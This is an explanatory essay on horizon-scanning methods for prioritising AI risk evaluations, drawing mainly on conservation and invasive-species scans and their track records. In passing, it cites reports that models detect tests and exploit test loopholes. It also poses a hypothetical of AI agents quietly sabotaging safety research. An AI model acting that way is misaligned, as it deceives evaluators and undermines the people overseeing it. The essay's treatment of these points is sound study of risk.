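# Horizon scanning methods for deciding which emerging AI risks to evaluate first

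## What a horizon scan is and what it has to decide

Horizon scanning is an organised search for threats and opportunities that few people know about yet. Conservation biologists, health agencies and government departments use it to pick out what deserves study before much evidence exists. Usually a panel of experts proposes candidates, scores them, discusses them and scores them again, until the list is short enough to act on.

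*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 AI risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks, ranging from privacy violations to weapons development. Many overlap, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses 24 groups that cover most of them. An evaluation is a test or study that measures whether an AI system has a dangerous capability or tendency, or how likely a harm is. A good one takes specialists, time and access to the system, so even 24 groups are a lot to evaluate.

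Existing safety tests mostly cover known risks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. It found that 170 of them (81%) check only for risks that the designers had defined in advance, and it placed only two in the category of risks that nobody had foreseen. Counting benchmarks is a rough way to measure effort, since a quickly assembled prompt set counts the same as a year's work, but the lean towards known risks is clear.

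Evidence on the newer risks is thin. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may lock in measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The report also says that testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A badly chosen evaluation is therefore more wasteful than it used to be.

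Which risk to evaluate first depends on whether a test result could change a decision, as well as on how severe the risk is. Suppose everyone agrees that AI help with a biological weapon would be catastrophic, and a developer already blocks the relevant answers whatever its tests show. Another test of that risk may change nothing. Testing a smaller risk that nobody has measured could be a better use of the time if a bad result would make the developer hold back a release. Decision theorists would compare the two tests by their value of information, which is the expected loss avoided by learning a test result before deciding what to do.

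### Scanning, monitoring, forecasting and risk assessment

A horizon scan is a structured search for emerging issues that are little known now and could matter within a stated period. The period varies. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* (Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues) looks five to ten years ahead. Scanners work from what practitioners call weak signals, such as a first paper on a new technique or an odd report from the field. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* (Garcia Gonzalez-Moral, Fairweather and colleagues) contrasts horizon scanning with evidence synthesis, where reviewers pool the findings of existing studies. Scanners often have no such studies to pool.

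Monitoring means watching a threat that somebody has already named. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, describe an online system that gathers reports of animal and plant disease for the Australian government. Analysts using it noticed that a British farm with oyster herpes virus had earlier bought used equipment from an infected farm in France. Australia then began decontaminating all used aquaculture equipment on arrival. This kind of work is valuable, but it helps to know beforehand which disease to search for.

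Forecasting assigns a probability to a specified event, such as a given virus reaching a given country by a given date. Someone has to specify the event first, and a scan is one way to find events worth forecasting. Risk assessment estimates the likelihood and consequences of a single risk in depth. Wintle and colleagues note that it works best for comparing risks of the same kind, such as two invasive species. Comparing ocean warming with a fungal disease of snakes is much harder, and a list of AI risks contains many pairs that are just as dissimilar.

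In practice, horizon scanning overlaps with monitoring. Wintle and colleagues count some monitoring as "issue-centred" scanning and use "exploratory" for the search for new issues. They also say that deciding what to act on typically comes after the scan and uses other tools. This leaves a gap for AI, because a panel can agree that a risk is new and plausible without judging whether a test of it would be informative, or even possible.

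### The Delphi method

Many of these panels borrow their procedure from the Delphi method, in which experts judge separately and anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and judge again. The RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, developed the method. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, dates its central idea, repeated questioning with controlled feedback, to his work with Olaf Helmer in 1953.

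In a Delphi experiment described in heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, seven experts, four of them economists, estimated how many Hiroshima-size bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Their first answers ran from 50 to 5,000. Further questionnaires narrowed the range to between 167 and 360, an estimate that was never tested. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) later described the experiment in a management journal article, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, and gave its aim as the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group.

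A typical exercise starts with a questionnaire in which experts estimate numbers, such as a date, a probability or a level of performance. Each expert answers alone, and nobody learns who said what. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, justifies this by citing studies of committees, which found that groups tend to follow whoever talks most and that success in swaying a group had no significant correlation with competence on the problem.

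The organiser then sends everyone a summary, normally the median (the middle answer when sorted) and the interquartile range (the range of the middle half of the answers), and experts may revise their answers. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which anyone whose answer falls outside the interquartile range has to defend it or reconsider. The organiser shares these reasons with the group, collects counter-arguments, shares those too, and asks for new answers. The median of the last round is used as the group's answer. Experts don't have to agree with it, and Dalkey treats a remaining spread of opinion as the normal outcome.

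In 1968 RAND ran ten experiments in which students, in groups of 11 to 30, answered about 350 almanac-type questions. Dalkey reports that, more often than not, anonymous feedback made the groups' estimates more accurate, while face-to-face discussion made them less accurate. But the feedback itself may not have caused the improvement. In an earlier RAND experiment, a control group answered the same twenty questions a second time without feedback and was as accurate as the group that had received it. Dalkey concluded that a good part of the gain came from "rethinking".

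Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, was much harsher. He called the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and wanted to replace it with more rigorous questionnaires. Some of that criticism still applies. Experimenters can look up the answers to almanac questions, but not to most questions about emerging risks. Dalkey himself conceded that when nobody can check the answers, one can say only that opinions converge. The experiments provide fair support for private answers and a second attempt, but much less evidence about whether experts can see ten years ahead.

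Organisers keep using the method because the alternatives look worse when data are scarce. Saeri and colleagues chose it for AI because evidence on many of the risks is limited and the field changes quickly. The World Health Organization adapted a two-step version from environmental scanning to choose diseases for urgent research. Si Mehand, Millett and colleagues (2018) write in *World Health Organization Methodology to Prioritize Emerging Infectious Diseases* that such decisions rest on partial information supplemented by expert opinion.

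Conservation scanners have made an important change to the method by holding a workshop between the two rounds of private scoring. This brings back the face-to-face discussion that did badly at RAND. They try to limit the harm by not telling participants who submitted which issue and by having each member score alone afterwards.

### From scores to a short list

A panel starts with a long list of candidates and narrows it to a short list for detailed discussion. To do this, someone has to combine many people's scores, and the calculation they use can change which candidates make the short list.

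In the example below, which uses invented numbers, five experts score four candidate risks from 1 to 1,000. Each cell shows an expert's score for a risk and, in brackets, where that risk ranks among the expert's four scores, with 1 as the highest rank.

| Candidate | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Mean score | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 320 (1) | 300 (2) | 350 (1) | 290 (1) | 20 (3) | 256 | 1 |
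| B | 280 (2) | 310 (1) | 260 (3) | 240 (2) | 30 (2) | 224 | 2 |
| C | 210 (3) | 240 (3) | 270 (2) | 180 (4) | 10 (4) | 182 | 3 |
| D | 150 (4) | 180 (4) | 200 (4) | 190 (3) | 1,000 (1) | 344 | 4 |

D has the highest mean score by a wide margin, although four of the five experts put it last or next to last. Expert 5 alone caused this by giving D the maximum and everything else almost nothing. Using ranks removes most of this influence, because an expert can put a candidate no higher than first, and a score of 1,000 counts no more than a score of 31 would. Ranks also give cautious scorers, who stay between 150 and 350, the same influence as people who use the whole scale. Taking the median of the ranks limits the influence that remains. D's ranks are 1, 3, 4, 4 and 4, so its median is 4, and it would still be 4 if Expert 5 had put D last. Sutherland and colleagues use this procedure, with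 confidential scores from 1 to 1,000, and publish the 15 issues with the best median ranks.

Dalkey also gives a more general argument for medians. If the true number lies below the group's median, everyone who answered at or above the median, which is at least half the group, is at least as far from the truth as the median is. The same holds in reverse if the true number lies above it. So the median always does at least as well as half the group. This guarantee is weak, because half of an ill-informed group can be far from the truth, and it applies only when there is a true number, which a combined score for novelty and impact doesn't have.

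Median ranks give little weight to Expert 5's outlying view, whether Expert 5 is exaggerating or is the only person in the room who has read the relevant paper. The second possibility is serious in a search for little-known threats, and it is the best argument for having experts give and discuss their reasons between rounds. Sutherland and colleagues also let any member argue for keeping an issue that scored too low for the short list.

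### How to tell whether a scan was any good

In another invented example, a panel considers 200 candidate risks and lists 20 of them. Ten years later, someone checks all 200 and finds that 16 have occurred.

| | Occurred | Did not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Not listed | 8 | 172 | 180 |
| Total | 16 | 184 | 200 |

Precision is the share of listed items that later occurred, here 8 of 20, or 40%. Recall is the share of actual occurrences that the panel had listed, here 8 of 16, or 50%. Doctors call these measures positive predictive value and sensitivity, respectively.

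Neither figure means much without the base rate, which is the share of all candidates that occurred. Here it is 16 in 200, or 8%. Twenty candidates chosen at random would have included an average of 1.6 that occurred, so a panel with eight did about five times better than chance, even though most of the candidates it listed did not occur. The overall share of correct calls is a poor guide, because a panel that listed nothing would have got 184 of the 200 candidates right, more than this panel's 180.

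Recall is the hard one to measure, because somebody has to follow the 180 candidates that the panel turned down. Even then, the measured recall would be too high if threats arrived that no one had proposed, since they would not appear in the table. With four such threats, the panel's true recall would be 8 of 20. Conservation scientists have checked what became of the issues on their first annual list, but Wintle and colleagues say that research is still needed on the issues a scan missed.

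Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If the panel had given each of its 20 listed risks a 40% chance, it would have been perfectly calibrated on them, because eight occurred. A rank such as "third on the list" can't be calibrated because it isn't a probability. A forecaster who gave all 200 candidates a probability of 8% would also be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts wouldn't help anyone choose among them. This is one reason auditors also use measures such as the Brier score, the mean squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes. Probabilities from experts aren't necessarily calibrated. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of expert belief, not as calibrated real-world frequencies.

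### Four questions for any scan

A horizon scan has to decide who proposes the candidate risks. The panel can only score what somebody has submitted, so that choice limits the share of important risks the scan can find.

The organisers of a horizon scan have to decide what the experts score, because scoring for novelty, severity or urgency produces different lists. Wintle and colleagues have found that even panels told to look for new issues tend to favour well-known and important ones.

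Checking a scan against what later happened requires a date and an agreed sign that a risk has arrived. Without them, almost any entry can be said to have partly come true.

The people who ran a scan know best what each entry meant, but they also have the most reason to count a near miss as a hit when they check the results. Outsiders need a written record to check a scan, and that record is often sparse. Garcia Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues reviewed 17 reports from their own institute, Britain's national scanning centre for health technology, and found that fewer than half explained how staff had decided which signals to include. None gave registration or protocol details, so readers could not compare what the scanners had planned with what they did.

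## The annual scan of threats to biodiversity

In *Conservation issues on the horizon*, Sutherland and Ockendon trace their annual scan to the introduction of biofuels. President George W. Bush announced a biofuels programme in his 2006 State of the Union address, and the European Union followed with similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed the possible environmental effects, and the harm became clear only much later. Sutherland and Ockendon thought conservationists might have foreseen the harm if anyone had been looking for it.

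Bill Sutherland, a conservation biologist at the University of Cambridge, led the first global scan in 2009, and his panels have repeated it every year since. They publish the procedure with each list and have checked some of the old lists, so outsiders can examine the method and part of its track record.

### From 96 submissions to 15 issues

For the 2026 scan, the seventeenth, 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers each submitted two to five issues. They drew on their own research and consulted others by email, on social media and in conversation. Sutherland and colleagues estimate that they consulted 700 people. Five of the 15 issues on the final list came from people outside the panel. One was the plastic cable that fibre-optic drones leave behind on Ukrainian battlefields, where it can kill birds and livestock. The organisers say that "more than 10%" of the people consulted were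 from outside Europe, the USA, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan, which is a low share for a list about global biodiversity.

The panel submitted 96 issues. The organisers set aside six about current shifts in government funding and merged two pairs of near-duplicates, which left 88. Each panellist then gave every issue a single score from 1 to 1,000 for its novelty and potential impact. In *A Horizon Scan of Global Conservation Issues for 2016*, Sutherland, Broad and colleagues define 1 as the score for an issue that is well known, or little known but unlikely to have much effect, and 1,000 as the score for one that is little known and likely to have a large effect.

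The organisers converted the scores to ranks and checked the issues with the best median ranks against the entry rules. That left 35 issues for a workshop in September 2025, which 23 panellists attended in person and three online. They discussed the issues one at a time and scored each again right after discussing it. The top 15 made up the published list. In the first scan, the panel had used a ten-point scale and mean scores; Sutherland and Ockendon say they changed to medians to reduce bias.

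The list always has 15 entries, so the panel would have to drop five if it found 20 serious threats and add five more if it found only ten.

### What the safeguards are for

Panellists score independently and confidentially in both rounds, as in the Delphi method, so that nobody has to follow a senior colleague. In *Researchers Identify Top Biological Conservation Issues of 2024*, an article in the student newspaper Marist Circle, Sutherland says that someone with strong views has little influence under this system: "They've got to convince other people that they're right." A persuasive speaker at the workshop can still influence the second-round scores, but the organisers reveal the ranking only at the end of the day, which makes it harder to score tactically for a favourite issue near the cutoff.

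Scoring 88 short texts is tedious, and panellists may judge the later ones less carefully. The organisers therefore randomly assign each panellist one of three lists, each with the issues in a different order, so that fatigue doesn't always affect the same issues.

Before the workshop, each panellist looks into four or five issues that somebody else submitted. With 26 panellists and 35 issues, each issue gets three or four readers. In the 2016 panel, the person who suggested a topic also could not be among the first three to speak about it. These rules are meant to stop people from promoting their own subjects, and they may have worked. *Ten Years On* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019), which reviewed a decade of scans, found little evidence of a link between the participants' expertise and the topics on the lists. Expertise still limits what a panel can notice, though, and Sutherland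 and Ockendon admit that they have struggled to find people with a good grasp of new technologies.

Panellists also report whether they had already heard of each issue. In 2026 the organisers treated an issue as too well known if more than 55% of the panel, or at least 15 of its 26 members, had heard of it. Three issues exceeded this threshold. The rule is meant to counter the usual drift towards familiar subjects. The threshold is a matter of judgement and has changed slightly over the years. The 2016 panel aimed for issues that fewer than half of its members had known about, and the 2024 panel used 50%. The 2026 organisers also replaced one issue that an earlier scan had covered and another that raised ethical concerns.

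Finally, any panellist can argue for keeping an issue that is too well known or ranked too low, so an issue backed by only one expert gets another chance. Panels have used this option less over time. The first panel kept six issues this way, the 2025 panel none and the 2026 panel one.

### Submissions written with generative AI

While preparing for the 2026 workshop, the organisers realised that someone had used generative AI to prepare two of the issues. They reviewed both and gave them extra scrutiny at the workshop rather than disqualifying them. Neither reached the final 15, but this is weak evidence of their quality because they faced a tougher examination than the other issues.

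An earlier panel had run a better test. In *A horizon scan of global biological conservation issues for 2024*, Sutherland, Bennett and colleagues describe how an AI specialist used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude to produce 20 topics, revising the prompt to exclude irrelevant ones. The organisers chose five and mixed them in with the human submissions. Only four people knew about this until the scoring was over. One of the five reached the workshop, where it ranked 24th out of 37.

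Blinding makes the comparison fair, but it covers only five entries from models available in 2023. People had also filtered the topics twice before the panel saw them. The trial doesn't show how well current models would do, and it gives no reason to exclude machine-written candidates from a scan. The bigger difficulty may be the number of these candidates, because every panellist has to score each issue.

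### What became of the first 15 issues

In their 2019 review, Sutherland and colleagues concluded that five of the 15 issues from the first scan appeared to have had "widespread salience and effects", including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile phones to collect environmental data. Six others had had moderate effects, one had had little effect and three had not emerged. One issue that has not grown in importance, according to Sutherland and Ockendon, is changes in denitrifying bacteria, which turn nitrogen pollution in coastal waters back into harmless gas.

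The reviewers used three measures of how each topic had developed: a short review of the evidence, counts of the scientific papers and news articles that mentioned it in the years before and after the scan, and a Delphi-style scoring exercise on how much its importance had changed. Anyone can repeat the article counts, but they measure how much people talk about a topic rather than its effect on wildlife, so synthetic meat could score well on press coverage alone.

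The reviewers also had to decide afterwards what counted as having emerged. The original entries, in *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010* by Sutherland, Clout and colleagues, are one-paragraph descriptions with no threshold for emergence.

The review also covered 12 conservation organisations that answered questions about the 15 issues in 2010 and again in 2018. In 2010, 77% had not heard of microplastics as an issue, 54% had not heard of synthetic meat, and 31% had not heard of using phones as environmental sensors. This is the review's most convincing result, because the panel had picked out subjects that were unfamiliar to many of the people who most needed to know about them, and some of those subjects became important within ten years.

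By 2018 the organisations had become more aware of all 15 topics, but the share working on a topic rose for only nine and fell for the other six. Nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the scan, because microplastics were widely covered in the news by then and organisations would have heard of them anyway.

### Weaknesses in the record

Eight of the 2019 review's nine authors had been on the panel that chose the 15 issues. That doesn't make their judgements wrong, and they deserve credit for reporting three failures. But the review's findings depend heavily on how they distinguished moderate effects from low ones.

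If only widespread effects count as success, the first list had a precision of 5 in 15, or 33%. If moderate effects count too, its precision was 11 in 15, or 73%. The small number of issues adds further uncertainty. Even if no one disputes the five successes, and the issues are treated as independent draws, 5 out of 15 is statistically compatible with a long-run success rate of about 15% to 58%.

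The review also lacks a base rate, because it didn't follow up the issues the first panel rejected. The panel started with 61 issues and listed 15, and the other 46 would make a ready comparison group. If a third of them had also gone on to have widespread effects, the panel's scoring and discussion would have added nothing to the work of the people who suggested the issues. Some of the 46 might also have become more important than anything on the list.

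Later look-backs have been less thorough. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2025*, by Sutherland, Brotherton and colleagues, describes its review of the 2015 list as a summary of issues that were "correctly identified as increasing in impact". Because the review picks out the successes, it can't be used to calculate a success rate. It also says that electric cars "far exceeded projections", because people had expected 2% of passenger cars to be electric by 2020 and the actual figure was about 5% of sales. This is the review's clearest numerical comparison, but it doesn't show that the projection was too low. The 2%, as worded, is a share of all cars, while the 5% is a share of new ones, and when a technology is growing fast, its share of sales is much higher than its share of the cars on the road.

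The 2026 look-back covers six of the 15 issues from 2016. The nine it leaves out include electric pulse trawling, power from mixing fresh and salt water, and managed bees that carry pest-control microbes to crops. Sutherland and colleagues do not explain how they chose the six.

### Artificial superintelligence, ten years later

One of the six issues was artificial superintelligence. The 2016 entry started with ordinary applications of AI, such as software that could identify butterfly species with 98% accuracy. Sutherland and colleagues then reported that some experts expected computers to surpass humans in various cognitive domains by 2050, including the ability to improve themselves. They noted calls for regulation to make sure that such systems respect human values, but were concerned that nobody seemed to be considering the environment in that discussion.

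In the highlights of the 2026 scan, Sutherland and colleagues write that "the rise of artificial superintelligence" has developed rapidly. But the look-back itself describes a more modest change, in which AI takes over conservation tasks that people used to do, such as identifying species and processing images and sound recordings. They worry that money will go to large organisations that can work remotely, at the expense of local knowledge and field skills. They don't say whether computers have overtaken people in the ways the entry described, or whether AI regulation now takes the environment into account.

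The panel deserves credit for telling conservationists in 2015 that AI would matter to them. Three of the 15 issues on the 2026 list build on AI. But the look-back did not score the superintelligence part of the entry, and the entry was so broad that something in it was almost bound to come true. In Sutherland and Ockendon's experience, the most successful issues are specific, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic, and vague ones are hard to respond to.

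### Preparedness as the aim

The scanners reply that they never set out to make predictions. In the first scan, Sutherland and colleagues wrote that the aim was to identify issues early enough for research and policy to respond, "not to predict the future". The environmental news site Mongabay likewise compares the 2026 scan to a risk register and says its purpose is to improve preparedness, not accuracy. In the 2024 scan, Sutherland and colleagues list three reasons why an issue may never materialise: the panel misread the signal, something else intervened, or the warning itself made the outcome less likely.

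The example of fishing in the central Arctic Ocean partly supports the reply. The 2016 panel warned that melting sea ice could open the area to uncontrolled fishing if international agreements failed. An agreement that took effect in 2021 bans unregulated fishing there for at least 16 years. In a simple count of hits and misses, the warning would be a false alarm, although the danger was real and governments dealt with it. But the scan deserves little of the credit, because the five coastal states had already signed a declaration against such fishing in July 2015, two months before the panel met.

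The reply is too convenient as a defence of the whole record. No outcome can count against the scan if an issue that grows is a sign of foresight and one that fades may be a sign that the warning worked. Sutherland and colleagues say that it isn't possible to determine whether listing an issue affected what happened to it. The claim that the scan improves preparedness needs separate evidence, such as an organisation that changed its plans because of an entry. The survey of 12 organisations comes closest to providing this, but it has no comparison group.

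The scan's low cost makes its modest record easier to accept. Sutherland and Ockendon put the annual budget at £9,000 as of the tenth scan, or £600 for each listed issue, and say that they often spent less. The Natural Environment Research Council, a British public funder, had paid about £60,000 in total for ten papers. These sums almost certainly exclude the working time of some two dozen experts, and the process took about four months in the 2016 scan. Even so, the scan is cheap, and a false alarm takes a reader only a few minutes to read.

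A list is worth reading if between a third and three-quarters of its entries turn out to matter, but someone dividing up a testing budget would want to know more before relying on it. A false alarm would waste far more time if each entry led to an AI evaluation that occupied specialists for months.

### The novelty rule and risks that everyone has heard of

The 2026 list omits the cuts to science and aid budgets that were hurting conservation at the time. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem surprising, but explain that the cuts did not meet the criteria because they were already happening and widely discussed. Leaving them out is sensible for a scan whose readers already knew about the cuts and wanted to learn about other issues.

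Dropping risks that many panellists have already heard of would be a poor rule for choosing what to evaluate in AI, because a risk can be well known and still untested. For example, a panel of 26 AI specialists might consider whether AI agents could quietly sabotage the safety research they help with. Nearly all of them would have heard of the idea, and 15 would be enough to strike it off, even if nobody had a good test for it. It would probably have scored badly anyway, because the scale from the 2016 scan puts well-known catastrophes at the bottom along with obscure trivialities. And if the risk did get onto the list one year but nobody tested it, the next panel might drop it because an earlier scan had covered it.

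Familiarity also depends on who is on the panel. Conservationists could count superintelligence as a new issue in 2015, when AI researchers were already arguing in public about how to regulate it. The percentage of panellists who have heard of a risk may have little to do with how much anyone has measured that risk.

The conservation scans offer only slight evidence of how this applies to AI. Four of the 96 submissions to the 2024 scan were about AI, in a year when public concern about it had surged, and none passed the first screening. Sutherland and colleagues don't say whether the panel found them too familiar or thought they mattered less to wildlife than the other candidates.

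The 2025 scan included a partial remedy. When more than 55% of the panel knew an issue, the organisers asked whoever had proposed it to explain in a sentence what was new about it or what "step-change" had occurred. Scientists already knew that the Thwaites glacier in Antarctica was melting, but it made the final list because recent research had shown that it was melting much faster than they had thought. An AI panel could likewise readmit a known risk when a new model made it more likely. But this would still exclude a known risk that had not changed, even if nobody had tested it.

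To catch that kind of risk, a panel has to ask separately how much is known and whether knowing more would help. In a smaller South African scan that took a similar approach, 14 biodiversity professionals chose ten issues and plotted them by scientific certainty and by how far society agreed about them (Seymour, Tolley and Zengeya, 2026, *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa*). Only one issue seemed manageable through better science alone. The other nine also needed social, economic and political work, and for such issues a test result alone may not change what anyone does.

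## Britain's invasive species scan and its ten-year check

A scan for invasive species is easier to check than the global conservation scan. The panel lists species that might arrive in a country within a set period, and researchers can later check which ones did. In 2013 a panel of ecologists drew up such a list for Great Britain. Peyton, Rorke and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the success of a horizon scanning approach*, compared the list with the species that had arrived by the end of 2022. They knew of no earlier study that had systematically tested how well these scans work.

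### From 591 species to 92

*Horizon scanning for invasive alien species with the potential to threaten biodiversity* (Roy, Peyton and colleagues, 2014) describes how 28 experts looked for species likely to arrive in Britain within ten years, establish self-sustaining wild populations and harm native wildlife. The experts worked in five groups, covering plants, land invertebrates, freshwater invertebrates, vertebrates and marine species. Over three months they reviewed 591 species that had not yet established such populations in Britain, starting from existing lists and adding others from the literature and their own knowledge.

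Vertebrates made up 335 of the 591 species and land invertebrates only 43, although there are far more insects than vertebrates. The experts knew too little about many insects to judge them, and they listed only species with good evidence of harm. Roy and colleagues admit that "lack of information does not denote absence of threat."

Each group scored its species from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely) on arrival, establishment and impact, then multiplied the three scores, for a maximum of 125. One low score lowers the product a lot, so a species with 5, 5 and 1 gets 25, less than the 27 of a species with three 3s. That makes sense for invasions, because a species that can't survive a British winter will do little damage however often it arrives. But a 4 doesn't mean twice the likelihood of a 2, so the product is neither a probability nor an expected loss.

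Only species that scored at least 3 on every criterion went forward, which left 245 for a two-day workshop in April 2013. The panel abandoned most of the Delphi safeguards there. Experts defended their scores in open discussion, settled some questions by majority vote and could override the scores. They had planned to rank every species individually but soon decided they couldn't, so they used bands. The quagga mussel came first, nine species shared places 2 to 10, and two bands of ten followed. Another 62 species went into an unranked medium-risk group, bringing the total to 92.

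The quagga mussel comes from the region around the Black and Caspian Seas. It can take over lake and river beds, and can cause toxic algal blooms by filtering the water. It was already common in the Netherlands and travels in ballast water and on pleasure boats, so the panel gave it the maximum score on all three criteria. Biologists reported it in Britain in October 2014, 18 months after the workshop, and it has since become established there despite the panel's warning.

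### What had arrived by the end of 2022

Peyton and colleagues found that 31 of the 92 species had arrived, a precision of 34%. The share was much higher at the top of the list.

| Place on the 2013 list | Species | Arrived | Share of band | Share of list down to this point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 9 | 90% | 90% |
| 11–20 | 10 | 3 | 30% | 60% |
| 21–30 | 10 | 4 | 40% | 53% |
| 31–92 | 62 | 15 | 24% | 34% |

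The last column falls smoothly, but the results for the individual bands don't. The panel was very good at picking its top ten. Below that, its ranking was of little help, because the second band did worse than the third and neither was far ahead of the unranked group. This pattern is encouraging for someone who can run only a few evaluations, since the top of the list matters most to them, although ten species are too few to estimate the success rate precisely.

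The workshop discussion may have made the ranking more accurate. Sixteen of the top 30 species all scored 100, so their scores could not determine their order. The panel put nine of these in the top ten, and eight arrived. It placed the other seven lower, and three arrived. The difference could be chance, but it is some evidence that open debate can add information to the scores, despite RAND's poor results with face-to-face groups.

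The arrival scores were also informative. Of the 46 species the experts had rated "very likely" to arrive, 22 did (48%), compared with nine of the other 46 (20%). Still, more than half of the "very likely" species had not arrived, and the panel never said what probability the phrase stood for.

Many of the successes came early. Of the 31 arrivals, ten are dated 2013 or 2014, and 17 are dated before 2016. *Developing a list of invasive alien species likely to threaten biodiversity* (Roy, Bacher and colleagues, 2018) cites the seven top-ten species recorded within two years of the scan's publication as a sign of the method's merits. These early arrivals are good evidence of accuracy, but they also left the authorities little time to prepare.

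The check defined "arrived" generously for animals. An animal counted if it had got into the wild, even if it never bred there, while a plant had to be maintaining its own population. Ten of the 31 successes are vertebrates, including a skunk, a coati and two kinds of turtle, and none of the ten has established a population. Another success is a lionfish that was seen in 2021 but not caught, so its exact species is unknown.

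The panel predicted that its species would arrive, establish and do harm. Only nine of the 92 (10%) have established. Authorities eradicated three more, or four according to another passage in the same paper. Peyton and colleagues did not test whether the species that arrived had harmed native wildlife, although concern about that harm was the reason for the list.

Peyton and colleagues also did not count arrivals among the 499 species that the panel reviewed and left off its list, so there is no proper base rate. Their other figures give a rough upper limit, because they found that 112 unlisted non-native species arrived during the period. Even if all 112 had been among the 499, only 22% of the rejected species would have arrived, compared with 34% of the listed ones. The panel therefore did better than a random draw from its own candidates, provided that Peyton and colleagues counted arrivals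 the same way for both groups.

### How many arrivals the list missed

The British check is unusual in having an estimate of recall, the share of arrivals that the panel had listed. Peyton and colleagues put it at 22%, because the list held 31 of the 143 recorded arrivals. They also quickly reviewed the 112 unlisted species and judged that 24 may harm wildlife, but were unsure about another 22.

| Unlisted arrivals counted as misses | Misses | Listed and unlisted arrivals | Recall |
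|---|---|---|---|
| All non-native species | 112 | 143 | 22% |
| Possibly harmful and uncertain species | 46 | 77 | 40% |
| Possibly harmful species only | 24 | 55 | 56% |

Critics and defenders of the panel can therefore use the same 31 successes to argue either that it missed nearly four in five arrivals or that it caught more than half of those that mattered. The 22% figure understates the panel's performance, because the panel was looking for harmful species and was right to leave out harmless garden escapes. An AI scan would face the same dispute if auditors counted every minor incident as a missed risk.

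But the 56% is probably too high. Peyton and colleagues reviewed the unlisted species for likely harm using current knowledge, whereas all 31 listed species count as harmful because the panel expected them to be. If ten of the 31 failed the same review, recall would drop to 21 of 45, or 47%. Recall would also be lower if any of the 22 uncertain species turned out to be harmful.

The listed and unlisted counts may also define arrival differently. Britain already had records of 19 of the 31 listed species before 2013. If the 112 unlisted species include only first-time arrivals, the listed species should meet the same test, which would make recall 12 of 124, or 10%.

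Some misses were probably unavoidable. Peyton and colleagues suggest that the panel may have missed a species because nobody knew in 2013 that it was harmful, how it could reach Britain or that people were trading it, or because the panel had no expert on that group of organisms. They also cite an estimate that a quarter of invasive species worldwide have no earlier history of invasion. A panel that requires good evidence of harm elsewhere will miss most of those.

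### Easy predictions, closer watching and familiar judges

In the statistical model that Peyton and colleagues fitted to the 92 species, the probability of arriving was 51.6% (95% confidence interval 33% to 70%) for a species that had turned up in Britain before and 22.6% (13% to 36%) for one that had not. The intervals are wide, but the direction of the difference is unsurprising because a previous arrival shows that there is a route into the country and a population near enough to use it.

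Species found in more countries of western Europe and the Baltic were also more likely to arrive. Only one of the 31 arrivals, the brown marmorated stink bug, had no earlier record from Britain or these neighbouring countries. What a species eats, whether it lives on land or in water, and how many routes it could take made no significant difference.

Given these results, a much simpler method might have worked nearly as well: listing the harmful species that had already reached Britain or its neighbours and sorting them by how often they had turned up. Peyton and colleagues didn't test this rule on the original 591 species, so nobody knows by how much the panel would have beaten it. The rule would be a fairer benchmark than picking at random.

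The same results limit what the scan can teach about AI. If one developer has already observed a dangerous behaviour in its own model, a panel could reasonably expect it to appear elsewhere, a bit as it might expect a hornet in northern France to reach Britain. The British record gives much less reason to trust a panel's view of a risk that nobody has seen.

The results may also look better because officials used the list to direct surveillance and publicity after the scan. People were therefore more likely to notice and report a listed species than an obscure unlisted one. This could inflate both precision and recall, because listed arrivals would enter the records while some unlisted arrivals went unnoticed. The greater white-toothed shrew, for example, reached Britain before 2015, but nobody identified it until 2022, from a photograph of one that a cat had killed.

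Some of the people who checked the list had helped make it. Where possible, the leaders of the original expert groups decided which species had arrived, and 15 of the check's 43 authors had also written up the 2013 scan. Peyton and colleagues argue that keeping the same experts made the two assessments consistent, and they asked outside recorders to review the results. The conflict of interest matters less here than in the biodiversity scan, because an arrival usually leaves a dated record that others can look up. It matters more for the 112 unlisted species, because calling one of them harmless raises the recall of the experts' own list.

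### The yellow-legged hornet

The yellow-legged hornet, also called the Asian hornet, hunts honeybees and other insects. It appeared in France in 2004, probably in a shipment of horticultural goods, and spread through Europe. The 2013 panel put it in the top ten, and it reached Britain in 2016.

*Horizon-scanning for invasive alien species with the potential to threaten biodiversity* (Roy, Rorke and colleagues, 2025) presents the response to the hornet as a success for scanning. After the prediction, the hornet went on Britain's alert list, officials asked the public to report sightings, and inspectors tracked hornets to their nests and destroyed the nests. Both this paper and the ten-year check report that the species has not become established.

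The scan may have strengthened Britain's response to the hornet, but it didn't prompt it. The 2014 paper mentions that officials had already co-ordinated contingency plans after hearing that the hornet was in France. The formal plan came later, in 2015, according to a summary of government policy on the politician Sarah Dines's website.

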